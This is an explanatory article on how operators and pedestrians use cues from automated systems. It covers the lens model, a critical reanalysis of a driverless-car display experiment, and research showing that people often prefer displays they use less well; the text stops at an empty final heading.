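# How operators of autonomous systems use cues, and how to design displays for experts, novices, older and younger users

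## Cues, displays and the supervision of autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for long stretches without a person at the controls, such as a car that steers itself along a motorway, an airliner on autopilot or a chemical plant under computer control. Most of these systems still have a human supervisor, called an *operator*, who may have to step in. Operators range from airline captains to car owners with no training. They find out what the machine is doing from cues. A *cue* is anything an operator perceives and uses to judge what is happening or what to do. Many cues come through *displays*, which include sounds and vibrations as well as screens. An *alert* is a cue designed to interrupt the operator and call for attention or action. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, want to know which cues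 operators act on and how to design displays for people who differ in training and age.

The engineer Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides a supervisor's work into six functions: planning the task, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Monitoring, diagnosis and intervention happen while the system runs. For example, the driver of a car that is steering itself watches the road and the dashboard, notices the car drifting towards the lane edge, judges whether the system will correct the drift, and takes the wheel if it probably won't. Bainbridge (1983) gave a similar description, in which the operator checks that the automatic system is working correctly and, if it isn't, calls a more experienced colleague or takes over. The operator needs cognitive skill to diagnose the fault and manual skill to stabilise the process.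 Bainbridge complained that designers automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought for how to support them. Supervising a private car is harder in one respect, because the driver has no experienced colleague to call.

### Planned and unplanned cues

A *planned cue* is one that a designer built in to inform the user, such as a car's warning lights, the chime for an open door, or the vibration in the seat when the car leaves its lane. An *unplanned cue* is one that nobody designed for that purpose. Some unplanned cues are still informative, such as a change in the engine note, the rumble of tyres on a rough shoulder, or a slight tug at the steering wheel. A driver may rely on these for years without thinking about them, and an engineer who improves the cabin's insulation can remove one unintentionally.

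Other unplanned cues distract operators and can cause them to miss planned ones. Cummings and Stimpson (2019), in *Identifying Critical Contextual Design Cues Through a Machine Learning Approach*, give the example of a mobile phone that vibrates in the car and captures the driver's attention, though the vibration was not designed to convey information about the car. They also include internal states such as boredom, which may lead a driver to look for a better radio station.

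Planned cues also fail without outside interference. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe two engine emergencies shortly after take-off. On Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, debris from a failed engine damaged many of the aircraft's systems, and the crew spent more than 90 minutes working through a flood of alerts. The alerts often directed them to repeat actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak increasingly unbalanced the aircraft. The crew eventually stopped working through the alerts, asked which systems still worked, and planned the landing from that. On American Airlines Flight 1400 in 2007, a single light indicated that a starter valve had stuck open. The pilots were not sure how to interpret it and did not consult its checklist. Moments later the engine fire alert sounded, apparently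 to the first officer's surprise.

### Partial and conditional automation

How much an operator can count on planned cues depends on what the system's designers expect of that person. For cars the usual reference is the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that an engineering body maintains. At Level 0 the car gives at most momentary help, such as a warning or emergency braking, and at Level 1 it either steers or controls speed. Levels 4 and 5 need no human driver, within limited areas and everywhere respectively. The two levels between them matter most for supervision:

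- *Partial automation* (Level 2): the car steers and controls speed, and the driver must watch throughout. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator, puts the driver's part as "you drive, you monitor".
- *Conditional automation* (Level 3): the car drives itself within limits, and the driver must be available to take over on request.

*Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' trade association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, states that under partial automation the driver must always be ready to take control "with or without warning". If no warning comes, the driver has to notice the problem from other cues, such as the road or the feel of the car. Under conditional automation, the driver relies far more on the *takeover request*, the alert to resume control, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere must understand it quickly.

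The levels describe roles rather than conduct, so a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver, as SAE International points out. The level also depends on which feature is running, so one car can operate at different levels within a single trip. This can cause *mode confusion*, in which the user believes the automation is in one state when it is in another. A driver who thinks the steering assistance is still on after it has switched off will wait for a correction that never comes. Cummings and Stimpson note that researchers have documented mode confusion in anaesthesia, airliners and military weapons systems as well as in cars.

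One standard remedy is to increase a cue's *salience*, or how strongly it stands out from its surroundings. Because salience is relative, a designer has to judge it against the rest of the display. Small text that is obvious on a bare panel may go unseen next to a large, bright map.

### Cue use before preference

To decide which cues to make salient, designers need to know which ones people use, planned and unplanned. Cummings and Stimpson argue that where safety is at stake, this matters more than which cues people prefer, because an operator's safety often depends on understanding the cues that the system provides. Use and preference can differ because people are often poor judges of what influences them. Cummings and Stimpson observe that designers mostly run surveys, focus groups and usability tests, and that much of the machine learning work on users predicts what people will choose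 or like, as in online product recommendations. They also argue that designers should fit systems to different classes of users, such as experts and novices, or older and younger users, but they did not test all of these examples. Their data came from an experiment with pedestrians, which recorded age and personality but did not compare experts with novices.

The argument is difficult to apply in practice because cue use must be inferred from behaviour, whereas a survey can record stated preferences directly. Sheridan had already called for human factors specialists to monitor what people do rather than what they say they do or like. Psychologists have had a method for part of this work since the mid-twentieth century.

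### The lens model

The method rests on the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, people usually perceive what they need to judge through a set of cues, as if through a lens, rather than directly. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the analogy to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider and credit Brunswik with making experiment and measurement central to it.

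The lens model places the true state, such as whether a motor is about to fail, on one side and the person's judgement of it on the other. Between them are cues, such as a temperature reading or a grinding noise, which indicate the true state imperfectly. A cue's *validity* is the strength of its relation to the true state, and its *weight* is how strongly the judgement varies with it. Accuracy is the agreement between the judgement and the true state. Kenneth Hammond took the model from perception into clinical psychology in 1955. Ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

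Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, apply the lens to how people judge whether an automated system deserves trust. They give four conditions for using a cue successfully, which also apply to displays in general: the cue must be relevant to the true state and available, and the person must detect it and use it properly. The starter valve light on the American Airlines flight met the first three conditions but not the fourth, so a brighter light would not have helped.

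The mathematics starts from two regressions, that is, two formulas that predict an outcome as a weighted sum of the cues. One predicts the person's judgement and the other predicts the true state from the same cues. The *lens model equation*, as Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, state it, links them:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

- $r_a$ is achievement: the correlation between the person's judgements and the true states.
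- $G$ is matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the person weights the cues as the environment does.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the environment: the correlation between the true state and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- $R_s$ is consistency: the correlation between the person's judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It falls when the same cues lead to different judgements on different occasions.
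- $C$ is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It picks up whatever valid information the person uses that the weighted sums leave out.

When $C$ is zero, achievement is the product of $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$. A designer can then ask whether an operator does badly because the cues are poor, the operator weights them wrongly, or the operator is erratic.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. Achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80. Matching was worse in tasks with more than three cues (0.71) than in simpler ones (0.88), which suggests that adding indicators may not help operators. Most of the tasks, though, were laboratory exercises in which the experimenter supplied the cue values, as seldom happens in real supervision. Where people had to find the cue values themselves, $C$ was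 larger (0.13 against 0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that people were relying on information missing from the investigators' models. Operators may likewise use unplanned cues, such as engine noise, which a regression cannot weight unless someone has recorded them.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator supervises an automated packaging line. There are two cues, a warning on a screen and the sound of the motor. An investigator records 400 occasions, 100 for each combination of cues, on which the operator decides whether to stop the line, and checks afterwards whether there was a real fault. All the numbers are invented.

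| Screen | Motor sound | Occasions | Real faults | Operator stopped the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Warning | Normal | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Normal | Rough | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Warning | Rough | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Asked to divide 100 points between the cues by importance, the operator gives 80 to the screen and 20 to the sound. The decisions tell a different story. Whatever the motor sounds like, a warning on the screen raises the chance of a stop by 10 percentage points. A rough sound raises it by 60, whatever is on the screen. With each cue coded 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal, the regression is

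$$\text{chance of a stop} = 0.1 + 0.1 \times \text{screen} + 0.6 \times \text{sound}$$

To compare this with the operator's 100 points, the investigator can use a formula from *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses. The formula divides the absolute value of each cue's correlation with the decisions by the sum of these values for all cues. Here the correlations are 0.10 for the screen and 0.60 for the sound, so the relative weights are about 14 and 86 out of 100, whereas the operator gave more points to the screen.

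The operator is also using the worse cue. The same regression, run on real faults, gives the screen a weight of 0.5 and the sound 0.2. If the operator's stops within each row of the table coincide with real faults only as often as chance would predict, $C$ is zero. With $G$ at 0.52, $R_e$ at 0.54 and $R_s$ at 0.61, achievement is then 0.17, and the operator catches 98 of the 180 faults and stops the line 82 times when there is no fault. If the operator's cue weights matched the environment and consistency stayed the same, achievement would be 0.33, nearly double. A designer who relied on the operator's own account would conclude that the screen was working, but one who had the regression would look for a way to make the operator give the screen warning more weight, perhaps by adding a sound of its own.

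The example is simpler than a real plant because its two cues vary independently. In a real plant, a failing motor tends to set off both the warning and the noise, so it is hard to tell which one the operator responded to. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for using the plain regression weight in such conditions because it does not shift when the cues become more or less correlated. This weight is the expected change in the judgement for one unit of change in the cue. The weights are still an inference, however. In *Represented but misread*, a study that applies the lens model to language models, Laubrock (2026) points out that researchers can inspect a model's internal states, while for human judges they have only the judgements.

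*Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* uses a lens model to reanalyse an experiment on detecting aircraft collisions. The reanalysis found the same main effects as the original analysis of variance, and showed more about which information people relied on and how the displays affected their judgements.

### Expertise, experience and age

Designing displays for different groups of users requires a way to tell who belongs to each group, and the obvious labels are imprecise. *Experience* is the time a person has spent on a task, such as flight hours or years of driving. *Expertise* is how well the person performs the task, which has to be measured by something other than time.

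Karelaia and Hogarth found no difference in achievement between people classed as experts and those classed as novices. After adjusting for task differences, they found that experts applied their cue weights more consistently, but that those weights fitted the environment no better than novices' weights did. These are averages across very different fields, and experts' performance in individual studies ranged from very poor to extremely accurate, so the result reflects how studies used the label "expert" as much as it reflects skill. The same analysis suggests why experience may teach so little. People improved more when they were told how the cues related to the outcome, and there was no evidence that learning only the outcome of each judgement helped. An operator whose system seldom fails receives little of either kind of information.

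Age is also only a rough proxy for ability. Reaction speed, hearing for high tones, vision in dim light and the ability to divide attention all tend to decline with age, but at different rates in different people, and knowledge of the task may grow over the same years. In the pedestrian experiment that Cummings and Stimpson reanalysed, older participants tended to make more safe crossing decisions than younger ones. Lowering the pitch of an alert will help a person who can't hear high tones, whether that person is 45 or 75. Allowing more time to respond addresses a different problem, such as slow reactions. To choose between these changes, a designer needs to know which ability is limited, and can't determine that from age alone.

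## A pedestrian display experiment analysed in two ways

A driverless car has no driver to wave a pedestrian across the road, so several companies have proposed mounting a display on the outside of the car. Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) tested such displays and concluded that they had no effect on how quickly people decided to cross. But Cummings and Stimpson (2019) reanalysed the same data and concluded that a large minority of the pedestrians had relied on the displays.

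Pedestrians, like operators, have to choose between planned and unplanned cues. In this experiment, the display was a planned cue, and the car's speed and distance were unplanned cues.

### The experiment

Fifty-five people took part in the experiment on a university campus. *Making driverless cars safe for pedestrians* (Clamann, 2017) describes how the researchers disguised a van to look as if it had no human driver. On the front grille they mounted one of three displays, or none. Two of the displays gave advice, telling the pedestrian to walk or not to walk, while the third gave information by showing the van's current speed. Clamann explained in Nextgov's *Will Pedestrians Be Able to Tell What a Driverless Car Is About to Do?* (2016) that a reading of zero would be safest, but that the main purpose of the speed display was to let people see that the van was slowing down.

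Each person completed 12 to 16 trials. The researchers compared decision times with an analysis of variance, which tests whether differences between conditions are larger than chance would produce. Neither the displays nor the speed of the van had a detectable effect. The only personal characteristics that mattered were age and conscientiousness, which the researchers measured by questionnaire. Older participants made safer decisions, and conscientious people took longer to decide. The conscientiousness finding is uncertain because *Development and Evaluation of Vehicle to Pedestrian (V2P) Safety Interventions* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a later report from the same laboratory, cites the experiment as showing that conscientious people crossed faster.

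After the trials, the researchers asked participants what information they had used. According to Clamann's slides *Did It See Me?* (2017), 76% had seen the display, 12% said they had used it and 4% named it as their primary piece of information. Far more named the vehicle's distance (56%) or its speed (46%). The 12% is self-reported, but *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, a 2018 survey of the field, describes it as the share of decisions that the display influenced, which would be a measurement of cue use.

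The sources also conflict on how many people wanted the displays. Cummings and Stimpson report that 46% thought driverless cars should have them, but Clamann's slides give 46% as the share who said a display made the decision easier. A person could hold either opinion without having used the display.

Legibility may partly explain the low use. To be readable from 100 feet (30 metres), letters must be about six inches tall, so the words "safe to cross" need a screen nearly four feet wide. The message is also ambiguous. On a four-lane road, as Clamann points out, pedestrians can't tell from it whether another car is coming in the next lane, and when several people are waiting, they can't tell which of them it is meant for. Still, three quarters of the participants noticed the display, so most of those who didn't use it had at least seen it.

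The displays may have affected some people even though the experiment found no effect on average. Suppose that 42% of people decide 0.11 seconds faster with one display than with another, and the rest show no difference. The average difference is then less than 0.05 seconds, which an experiment with 55 people could easily miss. Cummings and Stimpson looked for such a group.

### How a classification tree finds groups

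The researchers used classification trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. An analyst supplies cases whose class is already known, such as pedestrians who did or did not rely on a display, along with facts about each person. The algorithm tries every possible question, for example whether the person's extraversion score is 51 or more, and keeps the one that leaves the two groups least mixed. It then splits each group in the same way until a stopping rule is met. Each final group is labelled with its most common class.

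One common measure of how mixed a group is, which Cummings and colleagues used in their later pedestrian experiment, is the Gini index. With two classes it is

$$\text{Gini} = 2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the group that belongs to one of the classes. The index is 0 when everyone in the group belongs to the same class and 0.5 when the group is evenly divided.

Take an invented sample of 100 pedestrians, of whom 42 relied on the display. The index for the whole sample is 0.487. The algorithm compares two possible questions:

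| Question | Answer | People | Relied on the display | Gini | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion 51 or more? | Yes | 50 | 30 | 0.480 | 0.422 |
| | No | 50 | 12 | 0.365 | |
| Aged 40 or more? | Yes | 40 | 18 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| | No | 60 | 24 | 0.480 | |

Splitting the sample by age barely improves on leaving it undivided, so the algorithm chooses extraversion. If the tree stops there, it labels the 50 more extraverted people as relying on the display and the other 50 as not relying on it. These labels are correct for 30 of the first group and 38 of the second, an accuracy of 68%. Guessing that nobody relied on the display would have been correct for 58%, so the tree improves accuracy by only 10 percentage points.

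A search through many questions will also find some that fit by chance, so analysts usually build the tree on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest.

### The reanalysis

The experiment produced about 850 observations. Cummings and Stimpson built trees on random samples of these and tested them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times for each of three methods. The trees were meant to separate pedestrians who used the display from those for whom it did not matter, based on personality scores, demographics and whether the person crossed at a crosswalk.

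| Method | How it builds a tree | Accuracy | Whom it classed as using the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and frugal tree | Asks a few simple questions and ignores other facts | 62% | People at or above about the median for extraversion |
| Classification and regression tree (CART) | Chooses the best available split at each step | 67% | People with certain combinations of scores, including agreeableness and openness |
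| Evolutionary tree | Varies whole trees at random and keeps the better ones | 51% | Mostly people in certain ranges of extraversion, after a first split on openness |

Cummings and Stimpson wanted a method that was accurate, easy to interpret, stable and able to learn quickly from limited data. They judged CART the best overall on these criteria, but their own results on stability are less favourable to it. When they built the trees from 65% of the data instead of 95%, the variables in the top three levels of the CART tree changed, while those in the fast and frugal tree stayed the same.

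CART indicated that 42% of the participants, or about 23 people, had relied on the display more than on any other factor, such as the speed of the car. Cummings and Stimpson call these people early adopters, although using a display in an experiment is only weak evidence that someone takes up new technology early. They then ran a second analysis of variance on this group alone, comparing each person's times under the different displays. Among those who chose to cross, decisions took an average of 3.33 seconds with the speed display and 3.44 seconds with the advice displays, and were slowest with no display. The difference between the speed and advice displays had a *p*-value of 0.040, meaning that if both kinds of display led to equally fast decisions, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time.

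Cummings and Stimpson translate the 0.11 seconds into an extra 4 feet (1.2 metres) between the pedestrian and the oncoming car. The car speed that this implies is

$$\frac{4\ \text{feet}}{3.44 - 3.33\ \text{seconds}} \approx 36\ \text{feet per second} \approx 25\ \text{mph}$$

or 40 km/h. This is a plausible speed for a campus road, and the laboratory drove its cars at 25 mph in the later pedestrian experiment. The distance shrinks with the speed, however. At 10 mph the same 0.11 seconds is worth about 1.6 feet, and if the car is braking the gain is smaller still. The 4 feet also measures the advantage of one display over another. The advantage over having no display must be larger, given the order of the times, but the article does not state it.

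### Testing a group on the data that produced it

The weakest point in the reanalysis is how it formed the group. Training a classification tree requires cases whose class is already known, and Cummings and Stimpson do not explain how they knew which pedestrians had relied on the display. The interviews cannot have been the only source, since just 12% of people said they had used it. They describe the trees as grouping people by personality "as a function of decision times", which suggests that the classes came from the decision times. If so, the follow-up test compared decision times within a group that those times had helped define.

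Suppose the displays do nothing, and each of the 55 people happens, by luck, to have been a little faster with one display or another. An analyst picks out the 23 people who seem to gain most from the speed display and analyses only their data. Their apparent gain will average nearly one standard deviation and will be highly significant in an ordinary test. Cummings and Stimpson selected people through their personality scores, so the bias is weaker than in this example, but it remains because the algorithm would still have picked the scores and thresholds that best fitted the data.

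The *p*-value of 0.040 is close enough to the 0.05 significance threshold that even a small bias of this kind could account for the result. Three methods produced three possible groups, and each group allowed comparisons between several pairs of displays. The usual simple correction for just two comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.025, and the result would no longer be significant.

The trees' accuracy is also a concern. If 42% is the true share of people who relied on the display, guessing that nobody did would be right 58% of the time, as in the invented sample. CART beats that by nine percentage points and the fast and frugal tree by four, while the evolutionary tree does worse than guessing. This comparison is rough, because CART may have had to sort people into three classes (those who attended to the display, to the car's speed or to its direction), which would make guessing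 harder. But Cummings and Stimpson report no baseline. They also do not state whether they kept all of a person's trials together when they divided the data. If one person's trials fell on both sides, a tree's predictions could partly depend on scores that identify individuals, and its accuracy on new people would be lower.

In an experiment by Cummings and colleagues, thirty people walked towards a road while playing a maze game on a phone, which sounded an alert as a car approached. A CART tree sorted the 900 trials into safe and risky crossings with an accuracy of 83.3%. About 80% of the crossings were safe, so a baseline that labelled every crossing safe would have done nearly as well. The researchers had also chosen two of the tree's three variables, neuroticism and whether the person was born in the United States, because an earlier test on the same data had shown them to be important.

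The trees' results about users are also hard to use. The three methods gave different results for which personality traits mattered, as Cummings and Stimpson acknowledge in the caption to their diagram of the trees. Even if extraversion did predict who uses a display, a car has no way to detect whether a stranger at the kerb is an extravert. None of the trees they print splits people by age, although age was one of the two traits that mattered in the original analysis.

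The contrast between 42% and 12% may mean that many people used the display without realising it, which would fit the argument that people are poor judges of what influences them. It may equally mean that the tree misclassified many people. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Cummings and Stimpson acknowledge several of these limits. They warn that the choice of algorithm can significantly change the results, and that their participants, all from one campus, were too alike to generalise from confidently. They propose using machine learning to supplement controlled experiments, not replace them. On that view, the reanalysis produced the hypothesis that some people decide faster when a car displays its speed, and the next step is to test it on other people.

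### What a confirmatory test would need

The researchers would set the rule for who belongs to the group in advance, for instance "extraversion of 51 or more", and publish it with the planned analysis. They would then recruit new participants, measure their personalities before any crossing, and show each person every display in random order. The main analysis would test whether the display helps this group more than it helps everyone else. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other would not show this, because the two effects might hardly differ.

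Such a test needs many people. If the difference between two displays varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, the researchers need about 160 people from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.11 seconds. To show that the group gains 0.11 seconds more than other people, they need about 320 people in each group. An easier check would be to build the tree on half of the original participants and test the other half, but that would leave only about a dozen people in the group of interest.

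Decision time alone is also a poor measure of safety. The follow-up test covered only people who chose to cross, so a display that encouraged someone to step out in front of a moving car could have improved the average. A better experiment would also count unsafe crossings and include some trials in which the display conflicts with the car's movement, to show which of the two a person acts on.

The tree method may prove more useful with operators than with pedestrians. Cummings and Stimpson note that a self-driving car already records when the driver's hands are on the wheel and every control the driver touches. A car can collect these records from the same driver over months and could adjust its displays to what that driver has been missing, whereas it has only a few seconds with a pedestrian and no earlier records. Both cases require the same statistical precautions, which are easier to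 follow with large logs because there are enough people to hold some back for the test.

### External displays in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call these displays external human–machine interfaces, or eHMIs, and many favour lights over text. Clamann came to a similar view, telling Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, that the most likely solution was a simple light, like a brake light but on the front of the car. It would show what the car was doing and leave the decision to the pedestrian.

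People continue to like the displays. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, placed 40 participants in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. An external display improved their ratings of safety, trust and usefulness in all three roles. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) also used virtual reality, and reported in *Safe interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2025) that moving light signals promote confidence and safety.

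Studies that measure behaviour still find that the car's movement is a powerful cue. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (2026) found that an animated light on a car influenced whether people crossed, but less than the traffic did. The experiment varied the light's size, pattern and speed, and the time gap available for crossing. When the car travelled at constant speed, the gap had the strongest association with crossing (0.24, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one), followed by the speed of the animation (0.16). The size of the lit area had the weakest association (0.07).

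The best recent evidence on age comes from *Crossing in the dark* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 29 people aged 18 to 35 and 17 aged 64 to 77 in a simulator, a room with projected walls where participants walk across a virtual road. Two cars approached at 25 or 30 mph, 3 or 5 seconds apart, by day and by night. The second car braked in half of the ordinary trials, and in half of those braking trials a band of cyan light around its windscreen pulsed slowly while it braked. The researchers had told participants that the light meant the car was stopping.

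The light led both age groups to start crossing sooner, a clearer effect than any in the 2017 experiment. The instructions may have helped. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier simulator experiment in which an external display led pedestrians to cross earlier only if they were already familiar with it and the cars approached at lower speeds and with shorter gaps. When the car did not brake, older people who decided to cross set off earlier than younger ones, which compensated for their slower walking. Older people who waited for the car to slow down waited longer than younger people did.

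Lee and colleagues ended each block of trials with a failure in which the light pulsed but the car kept going at 30 mph. This kind of conflict between cues shows which one a person is using, and it mainly affected the younger pedestrians. The result is tentative because there were only 17 older participants and each person experienced the failure only twice.

Older people may express more trust in these systems than younger people do and yet depend on them less at the kerb, so asking people about trust could mislead a designer. In the phone experiment by Cummings and colleagues, whose participants were aged 19 to 57, older participants were more inclined to prefer the app's judgement to their own (correlation 0.55). Lee and colleagues cite a video study in which older pedestrians felt more positive about cars with external displays, and their acceptance fell less after they saw one malfunction.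 Older participants in the simulator may have depended less on the displays because many of them waited until the braking was obvious, and a car giving a false signal never braked.

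## Displays that people prefer but use less well

In the pedestrian experiment, 46% of participants spoke well of the displays and 12% said they had used them, but the experiment could not show whether the displays people liked would have served them better. Experiments with maps and charts can, because questions about them have right answers. Researchers measure how quickly and accurately people answer with each version, and ask which they prefer. Sometimes people prefer a version that makes them slower or less accurate. Andre and Wickens (1995) called this a preference-performance dissociation in *When Users Want What's NOT Best for Them*.

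### Naive realism

In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) reported that, while testing displays for the US Navy, they repeatedly found that people preferred displays that looked like the real scene and expected to do better with them, even when they did worse. Naive realism is the mistaken belief that a lifelike picture is easy to read accurately. They attribute this belief to everyday experience, in which seeing feels effortless and complete, so people expect the same of a lifelike display.

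Naval displays usually mark ships and aircraft with flat, abstract symbols. Researchers compared these symbols with miniature three-dimensional models. Users rated the models more highly and expected them to help, but identified objects better with the symbols in tests of naming, memory and visual search. One reason is that many real aircraft look alike, so accurate models of them do too, whereas designers make each symbol distinct. Perspective also makes the models ambiguous, because a tilted model may show an aircraft that is descending or one that has turned.

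People also misjudge distances in perspective views. A patch of ground looks half as wide but about a quarter as deep when it is twice as far away. People tend to assume that depth shrinks at the same rate as width, so they would judge the patch to be about half as deep as it is. The error grows towards the back of the scene.

Another experiment is closer to an operator's work. People who return to a busy display after an interruption often miss what changed while they were away, and they overestimate how well they can spot changes. Smallman and St. John built a tool that detected important changes and listed them in a table. It improved response times by as much as 80%, and users no longer missed any changes. The researchers then tried a more lifelike aid, an instant replay that showed recent events at high speed. People did worse with the replay than with no aid, because they missed new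 changes while watching the old ones. Many participants and many of the researchers' human factors colleagues had expected the replay to be useful.

These are summaries of several experiments, mostly without sample sizes, and Smallman and St. John do not compare trained naval personnel with students. But their colleagues' wrong guess about the replay suggests that professional knowledge is weak protection.

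Later work is more favorable to realism. *Are realistic details important for learning with visualizations* describes reviews in which realistic detail helped people learn concrete visual information but did not help, and sometimes hindered, more abstract reasoning. In the navigation experiment *The influence of landmark visualization style on task performance*, 82.6% of participants preferred realistic landmark buildings on a mobile map and 8.7% preferred abstract ones, but people navigated equally well with either kind. The route was so easy that almost everyone did well, so the experiment could hardly have found a difference, but the preference seems to have been harmless on that task.

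### Choosing a weather map

Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012) ran three experiments with weather maps in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*. In the first, undergraduates answered questions using maps that either showed only what the question required or added irrelevant detail such as terrain and state boundaries. The extra detail slowed the students down and increased their errors. The students also judged which maps would work best. Ziv, Lidor and colleagues (2020) report in *Preference-Performance Dissociation in Golf Putting* that the students chose the simplest map 67.3% of the time and a map with irrelevant geography about a third of the time.

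Most of the choices were therefore good. The review *Decision making with visualizations* cites the work as showing that novices prefer realistic maps, but these figures don't support a claim that strong. Still, a third of the choices were bad, which is a lot for a task in which the simplest map contained everything people needed.

The second experiment tracked students' eye movements. With the complex maps, they looked more often at both the irrelevant and the relevant regions. The clutter may have made the useful information harder to take in, even when they were looking at it.

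Experienced meteorologists took part in the third experiment. They were as likely as undergraduates to prefer the realistic maps, and more likely to choose maps with weather variables that the question did not require. Like the undergraduates, they were slower and less accurate with complex maps. Ziv and colleagues describe the meteorologists as postgraduate students, so they may have had less practice than working forecasters.

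However, a forecaster could have a good reason for wanting the extra variables. Hegarty herself says in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users, Less May Be More* that a complex map may slow down a judgement about one variable but give the forecaster a deeper understanding that helps in anticipating tomorrow's weather. The experiment measured only judgements about one variable. This reason does not apply to state boundaries, which have no effect on the weather.

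### Salience and knowledge

A designer can make the relevant information stand out instead of leaving the choice to users. Hegarty, Canham and Fabrikant (2010), in *Thinking About the Weather*, found that whether this helps depends on what the user knows. Participants had to infer wind direction from a map. Wind direction depends on air pressure, but the original design showed temperature, which was irrelevant, in strong colours.

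Hegarty (2011), in *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays*, describes how the researchers redesigned the map by muting the temperature colours and making the pressure systems more prominent. They then ran a computer model that predicts salience from colour, intensity and orientation, adjusting the map and rerunning the model until the pressure systems were among the most salient regions.

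Making the pressure systems stand out on the maps did not affect participants' accuracy before they had learned any meteorology, but it improved their accuracy once they had learned how pressure affects wind. Their eye movements depended mainly on the task and on what they had learned, so the design seems not only to have attracted their gaze but also to have made the pressure systems easier to interpret once they were looking at them.

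A more salient cue is therefore of little use to novices until they know what follows from it, as with the starter valve light on the American Airlines flight. A designer can teach novices the principle or build more of the inference into the display. In Hegarty's example of a power plant, the fluid in four reservoirs must stay at the same level. If the display lines them up side by side, an operator can see that one is out of line without comparing four readings, but still has to know that the levels should match.

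The result is also a reason to test displays after users have been trained. A designer who tested both weather maps on untrained people would have found no difference in accuracy and might have rejected the better one.

### Why people misjudge what helps them

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often don't know what influences them, which is a problem for surveys that rely on them knowing. In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory, much the same one an onlooker would offer.

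In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people's preferences for AI help depended strongly on how much effort the writing would take (correlation 0.597) and hardly at all on how urgent it was. Yet when they ranked what mattered to them, urgency came first. The mean ranks were close (2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort), so people seem to have failed to tell the two apart rather than reversed them. They also mentioned urgency more often later, in 66% of their reflections at the end compared with 20.3% of the reasons they gave immediately after a choice.

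This fits Ericsson and Simon's well-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to at the time but are much less reliable when they explain it later. But even reporting at the time can cause problems, and *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) cites psychological research in which talking through a decision drew people's attention to features that were easy to put into words but often unhelpful. Its participants were therefore asked only to choose between charts. This avoids poor explanations, but it doesn't show whether people read the chart they like better than the other one.

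Familiarity can shape preferences as well. In *Task-Based Effectiveness of Basic Visualizations* (2017), people preferred tables and bar charts for finding clusters and judging distributions, although other charts worked better for those tasks. Some participants gave familiarity as a reason.

Expert opinion cannot replace testing. Statisticians long advised against pie charts, but Hegarty cites experiments in which people made complex comparisons more efficiently with pie charts than with bar charts. Ziv and colleagues describe a study in which 20 professional ergonomists, whose job was to judge such things, rated five menu interfaces. The interface that led to the best performance received the lowest rating, though the ranking is uncertain because only four ergonomists examined each interface.

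Practice with feedback can correct people's expectations about how much realism they need in a display. Smallman and Cook (2011), in *Naïve Realism*, asked people to lay a concealed route across terrain, using displays with more or less realistic detail. People generally expected to need more realism than they did, and a less detailed display helped by revealing the overall shape of the land. People with high spatial ability adjusted their expectations just by doing the task, while those with low spatial ability adjusted only after explicit feedback on their performance.

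Preferences can also change when people move from a sketch to a working display. In *Tensions between Preference and Performance*, Knoll, Koesten and colleagues (2024) designed charts of medical network data for medical researchers and for people without medical knowledge. At the sketch stage, people strongly preferred an attractive and novel design to one based on visualisation theory. With working prototypes, this preference mostly disappeared, and people mostly performed no better with the attractive design.

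### How often preference and performance disagree

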